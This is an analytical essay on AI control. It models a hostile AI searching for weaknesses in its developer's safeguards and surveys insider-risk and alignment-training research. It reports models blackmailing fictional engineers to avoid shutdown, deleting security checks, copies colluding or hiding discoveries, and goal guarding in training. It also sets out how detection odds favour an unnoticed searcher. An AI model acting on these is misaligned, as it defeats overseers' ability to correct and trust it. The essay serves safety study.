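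With a million bugs to find, the attacker finds about one every 1,000 hours of work, or one a year. Anderson writes that the officer finds 100,000 bugs in that time and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. But the officer's ten million hours, at one bug per 1,000 hours, give only 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. The officer therefore does 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Anderson's error favours the defender, so correcting it strengthens the argument.

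The same reasoning works for other figures. Suppose there are B bugs and each takes T hours to find on average. If the attacker tests for a hours and the defender for d hours, the number of bugs that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is roughly

(aB/T) × e^(−d/T)

The attacker can use any bug, so he benefits from the total number of them. The defender has to find particular bugs, so testing does little good until d is at least as large as T. The officer would need a d of about three billion hours, which would take 300 years, to have a 95% chance of finding the attacker's one bug.

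Anderson considers three ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker can compensate by recruiting 100 volunteers. A single fix, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Or engineers could make the part of the system that matters for security so small that they can find all its bugs. If that part had only 100 bugs, the attacker would need about 10,000 years to find one. Anderson doubts that companies would build such systems, because software companies compete to attract application developers, and these systems would make applications harder to develop.

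### Putting a model in the attacker's place

A model can put in far more hours than a man with a day job. A thousand copies running all year would work about 8.8 million hours, nearly as many as the officer. At the man's rate of discovery, they would find about 8,800 bugs, and the officer would have missed nearly all of them.

But the developer can also run copies to look for bugs. The table shows what happens if both sides in Anderson's example get the same multiple of their original hours and the officer fixes every bug he finds.

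| Both sides' hours multiplied by | Bugs the attacker finds in a year | Share of these the officer has missed | Bugs the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | About 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Cheap labour helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender once there is enough of it to find almost every bug. A real company might not reach that point, because someone also has to fix the bugs. Anderson jokes that the officer would send so many reports that Microsoft would start deleting them unread.

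Anderson also assumes that different testers find different bugs. This may not hold if the attacker and the tester are copies of the same model, since they would tend to look in the same places. The developer's copy might then find the attacker's bug much more than 1% of the time. Defenders against human attackers have no such copy to test with. But if the model is hostile, the copy presumably is too, and it might not report its best discoveries.

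The largest change concerns the cost of searching. Anderson's attacker can test his own copy of the software at home, where nobody sees him fail. A model that tries things on the developer's real safeguards may give itself away. Suppose that it finds a weakness once in 1,000 hours of searching, like Anderson's attacker, but that the developer notices the search once in 100 hours. The chance that the model finds a weakness before the developer notices is then

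0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

With a thousand copies searching, the first copy to find a weakness and the first to be caught both do so a thousand times sooner. The chance that a copy finds a weakness before any is caught is therefore still 9%, and the developer can hold the risk there by stopping every copy after the first catch. If it stops only the copies it catches, about 90 of the thousand will find a weakness. Unlike police who arrest one burglar, a developer who catches one copy can stop the others, because they all run on the same weights.

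The developer's advantage over its own model shrinks as the model becomes more capable. A model that finds a weakness every 100 hours on average, and gives itself away every 1,000 hours, will find one before being caught about 91% of the time. A model can also do some of its searching unseen. It may have read about common defences during training, and an agent that maintains the company's code may come across a weakness while working. The pessimism of computer security is therefore almost fully justified for a hostile model that can search unnoticed, but much less so for one that risks exposure with every attempt.

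### The advantages on each side

| Advantage | Who has it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the opponent | Developer | A schemer may behave well in training and keep its aims |
| Inspecting the opponent | Developer | Researchers can read only part of what goes on inside a model |
| Testing it many times | Developer | The model may recognise a test |
| Learning from one caught attempt | Developer | The developer has to recognise the attempt and be willing to act on it |
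| Broad access | Model | The developer decides how much to grant, though less access may mean less useful work |
| Speed | Model | The developer can delay important actions until someone has checked them |
| Many copies | Model | One copy's mistake can expose all of them |
| Knowledge of published defences | Model | The model may not know which ones its developer uses |

A developer can offer its own model the same temptation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without the model remembering any earlier offer. Anthropic tested Claude this way when it replayed Claude's incidents with edited evidence. This kind of testing has no real equivalent with human attackers, because a bank clerk, for example, would remember the earlier offers.

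The last of the developer's advantages depends partly on money. If one of a hundred human programmers keeps putting dangerous code into a company's product, the company can dismiss that programmer and lose 1% of its workforce. If a hundred agents share the same weights, any remedy affects all of them, which makes it more thorough but also gives the company a reason to treat the first bad incident as a fluke.

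### Insiders and outsiders

In 2025 Shlegeris compared how large companies defend against outsiders and insiders. Against outsiders, such as Facebook's users, they rely mostly on fixed, automated limits. For example, nothing a user types into a new post should let them read a stranger's private messages. Facebook's engineers are insiders who need much wider access to do their jobs, so fixed limits aren't enough. Companies also have engineers review each other's code and approve each other's most sensitive commands, which takes human labour.

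Insiders are easier to deal with in two respects. There are fewer of them, and they have less chance to keep trying until something works. A company that catches an engineer trying to break its security measures can often fire them or call the police.

Shlegeris thinks AI agents combine the hard parts of defending against insiders and outsiders, because they need an insider's access but, like outsiders, may greatly outnumber the people defending the system. He still thinks developers have enough advantages to make control worth studying.

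His point about iteration only partly applies to models. A developer can stop an agent's search early, as a company can with an employee, but the threat of punishment may not deter the agent from starting. One reader commented that current agents have nothing to gain from behaving well or to lose from behaving badly. A schemer would have something to lose, since the developer might retrain it before it achieved its aim, so it might be more cautious than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and harder to catch.

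Another reader pointed out that human insiders have different interests, which makes it hard for them to conspire. An accountant and an electrician, for example, would struggle to agree on a plan to cheat their client. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they may find it much easier to conspire. Having one copy review another's code may then give the developer much less protection than having one person review another's.

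The main disagreement was about how much access agents would have. Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies often imagined keeping agents inside small, tightly restricted systems. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that agents confined this way couldn't do an engineer's job. Several readers thought companies would restrict agents anyway. One noted that human programmers would also work faster with full access to a company's live database, but most companies don't give it to them. Another argued that agents will put up with restrictions that people wouldn't, such as asking for permission a thousand times a day.

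If these readers are right, developers can use Anderson's third way out and keep the security-critical part small. If Shlegeris is right, they will face the same commercial pressure that made Anderson doubt this would happen. Neither side offered measurements, so it is hard to say how much useful work a developer would lose by restricting its agents.

Some readers rejected the comparison with insiders. One wrote that AI is a tool, like a script or a macro, and that a company can explicitly enforce its AI's alignment, which it can't do with its staff. Someone replied that this is true only if the company limits the AI to a list of permitted actions, because otherwise models will sometimes delete security checks even when told not to.

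The company does own the system and decide what it can touch, as the objection says. But whether or not a model counts as a tool, its owner doesn't know in advance everything it will do, whereas an administrator can read a script and work out what it will do. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) makes the same contrast between traditional software, whose behaviour engineers could trace to a particular piece of code, and models, whose behaviour they can't trace to particular weights or training data.

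### Who treats models as insider risks

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommends treating all advanced models as insider risks because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence, "not because they are necessarily malicious". He wants the controls on a model to be outside it, following a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Models can help check each other, but he warns that a company may end up with one opaque system monitoring another.

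Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a June 2026 memorandum written with the AI Policy Network and aimed at the US government. The memorandum reduces the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: an insider has authorised access, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. Models increasingly have this access. Some now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have also shown that they can sabotage work, leak information and hide what they are doing. But most existing rules refer to "a person", so they may not cover a model.

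Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This fairly describes the harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. It is less convincing as a claim about how likely the harm is or how to prevent it. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily misbehave in real use.

The security specialists Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer had argued a year earlier that an AI can be an insider, in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones, because AI can absorb more information about how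 to avoid detection and is better at spotting patterns in it. Martin and Mercer would still use the methods organisations use for people, such as checks before granting access and monitoring afterwards.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against attacks from outside but can't be the answer to AI insiders. It also raises the concern that AI companies fund or carry out much of the research on AI safety and security, and compares this to tobacco companies sponsoring research on smoking.

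The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also includes models in its measures against insider threats. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires AI companies to check the backgrounds of people with access to unreleased models, train staff to recognise insider threats, look for tampering in training data, and keep models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out.

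Nadella and Apollo Research both include unintended harm in insider risk, and Martin and Mercer note that AI systems, like people, sometimes cause harm unwittingly. Calling a model an insider risk therefore doesn't imply that it has malicious motives, but it is still a good reason to limit and monitor the model's access.

Defences designed for people may also work poorly against models. When DeepMind published its plan for controlling its own agents, Rohin Shah told *Fortune* that "AI is systematically different from humans". *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), which includes the interview, mentions speed and scale as two of the differences.

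John Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, gave access permissions as another example. Companies usually grant them by job, so a systems administrator can do things that a receptionist can't. But an agent may do parts of several jobs within a few minutes, and it may be unclear whom it is working for. Flynn therefore wants permissions to change with the task, so that an agent could open a database for one piece of work and lose that access minutes later. Such frequent changes would be exhausting for a human employee, but they could give developers finer control over agents than companies have ever had over their staff.

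### Whether training still separates the two problems

The clearest difference between misuse and misalignment remains that developers can try to train a model not to become hostile, but can't train criminals to be honest. Training can prevent a model's hostility altogether, whereas every other advantage in the table only helps the developer cope with it.

Anthropic has had some success with this. In tests in 2025, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to the fact that nearly all of the safety training had used ordinary chat, so the models hadn't learned how to behave as agents with tools. They apparently fell back on what they had learned from their original training text about how an AI would act in such a story. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario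 a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. The researchers got equally good results with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the improvement was more likely to carry over to other situations. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment.

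Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar 2025 result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic. Standard alignment training made their model behave safely in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

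A schemer could deliberately make matters worse. If it knew that it was in training, it might behave as the developer wanted so that training would not change its aims, which researchers call goal guarding. The developer would still control the training, but the model would largely control the behavior that the training acted on. Someone who assumes that a model is already hostile should therefore expect less from further training than someone who is trying to prevent hostility. If a model is caught scheming, discarding it and training another may be safer than continuing to correct it.

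### Training on text about misaligned AI

Training might also make a model hostile by accident. Language models learn from internet text, which includes science fiction about AI that kills people and research papers about scheming AI. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner warned that a model trained on predictions that AI will have bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. If so, control researchers could add to the problem whenever they publish an account of what a hostile model might do.

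Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faced a choice and behaved either badly or well. The researchers then asked the models thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a particular situation, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They had based the invented documents on only some of these questions.

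| What the model had read about AI | Misaligned answers, questions used for the documents | Misaligned answers, questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| The usual internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The usual text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| The usual text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of misaligned AI had a small effect, and none on the held-out questions. Choosing at random would produce the misaligned answer 50% of the time, so a score of 51% is little evidence of hostility. The stories of aligned AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions.

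Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them useful assistants. After this, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on only the usual text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. The bad effect lasted when they added those stories only near the end of the original training. The benefit of stories of well-behaved AI also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on only the usual text.

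These models were far too weak to work as agents, and the researchers measured only which of two answers they chose. One reader of *Alignment Pretraining* also suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the invented documents and the questions. Another thought the method might be better at hiding early signs of misalignment than at preventing misalignment itself. On this view, the danger comes from capable agents that see power as useful for whatever they want, which an agent can work out without having read about it.

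OpenAI tried the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini, using some of the same documents. It reports in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) that stories of misaligned AI made the model give worse answers to similar questions, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chats, the model behaved at least as well with stories of either misaligned or well-behaved AI as it did with no stories. In tests of the model as an agent, neither kind of story made a significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well.

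Anthropic's results were more encouraging. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories of admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles, its rate of blackmail in tests fell from 65% to 19%, and such improvements survived later training in their experiments. They used different documents, models and tests from OpenAI, so it isn't clear why the results differ. Neither company has shown that text about hostile AI makes a capable agent hostile.

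In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published its own scenario about misaligned AI, had already argued that such text is unlikely to matter much because later training has more influence. The group says this is why Claude behaves like a helpful assistant and not like the Terminator. In the clearest earlier experiment, researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks, and it did cheat more. But cheating fell sharply after every kind of later training that dealt with the model's behaviour. The group adds that any one essay is a tiny part of the training data, and that AI companies could remove the text if it proved harmful.

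In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical". The experiments since then give developers a reason to add good examples to training data. They give only a weak reason to worry about bad examples, and almost no reason to stop publishing research on control.

A better reason to be careful about some of this research is that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching, as Tice and colleagues point out. This would help a hostile model even if its reading played no part in making it hostile. Unlike a bank, which can't control what burglars read, developers can leave such material out of the training data. But one of the researchers expected that removing all text about misalignment would make models much worse at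 reasoning about AI, and so less useful for alignment research.
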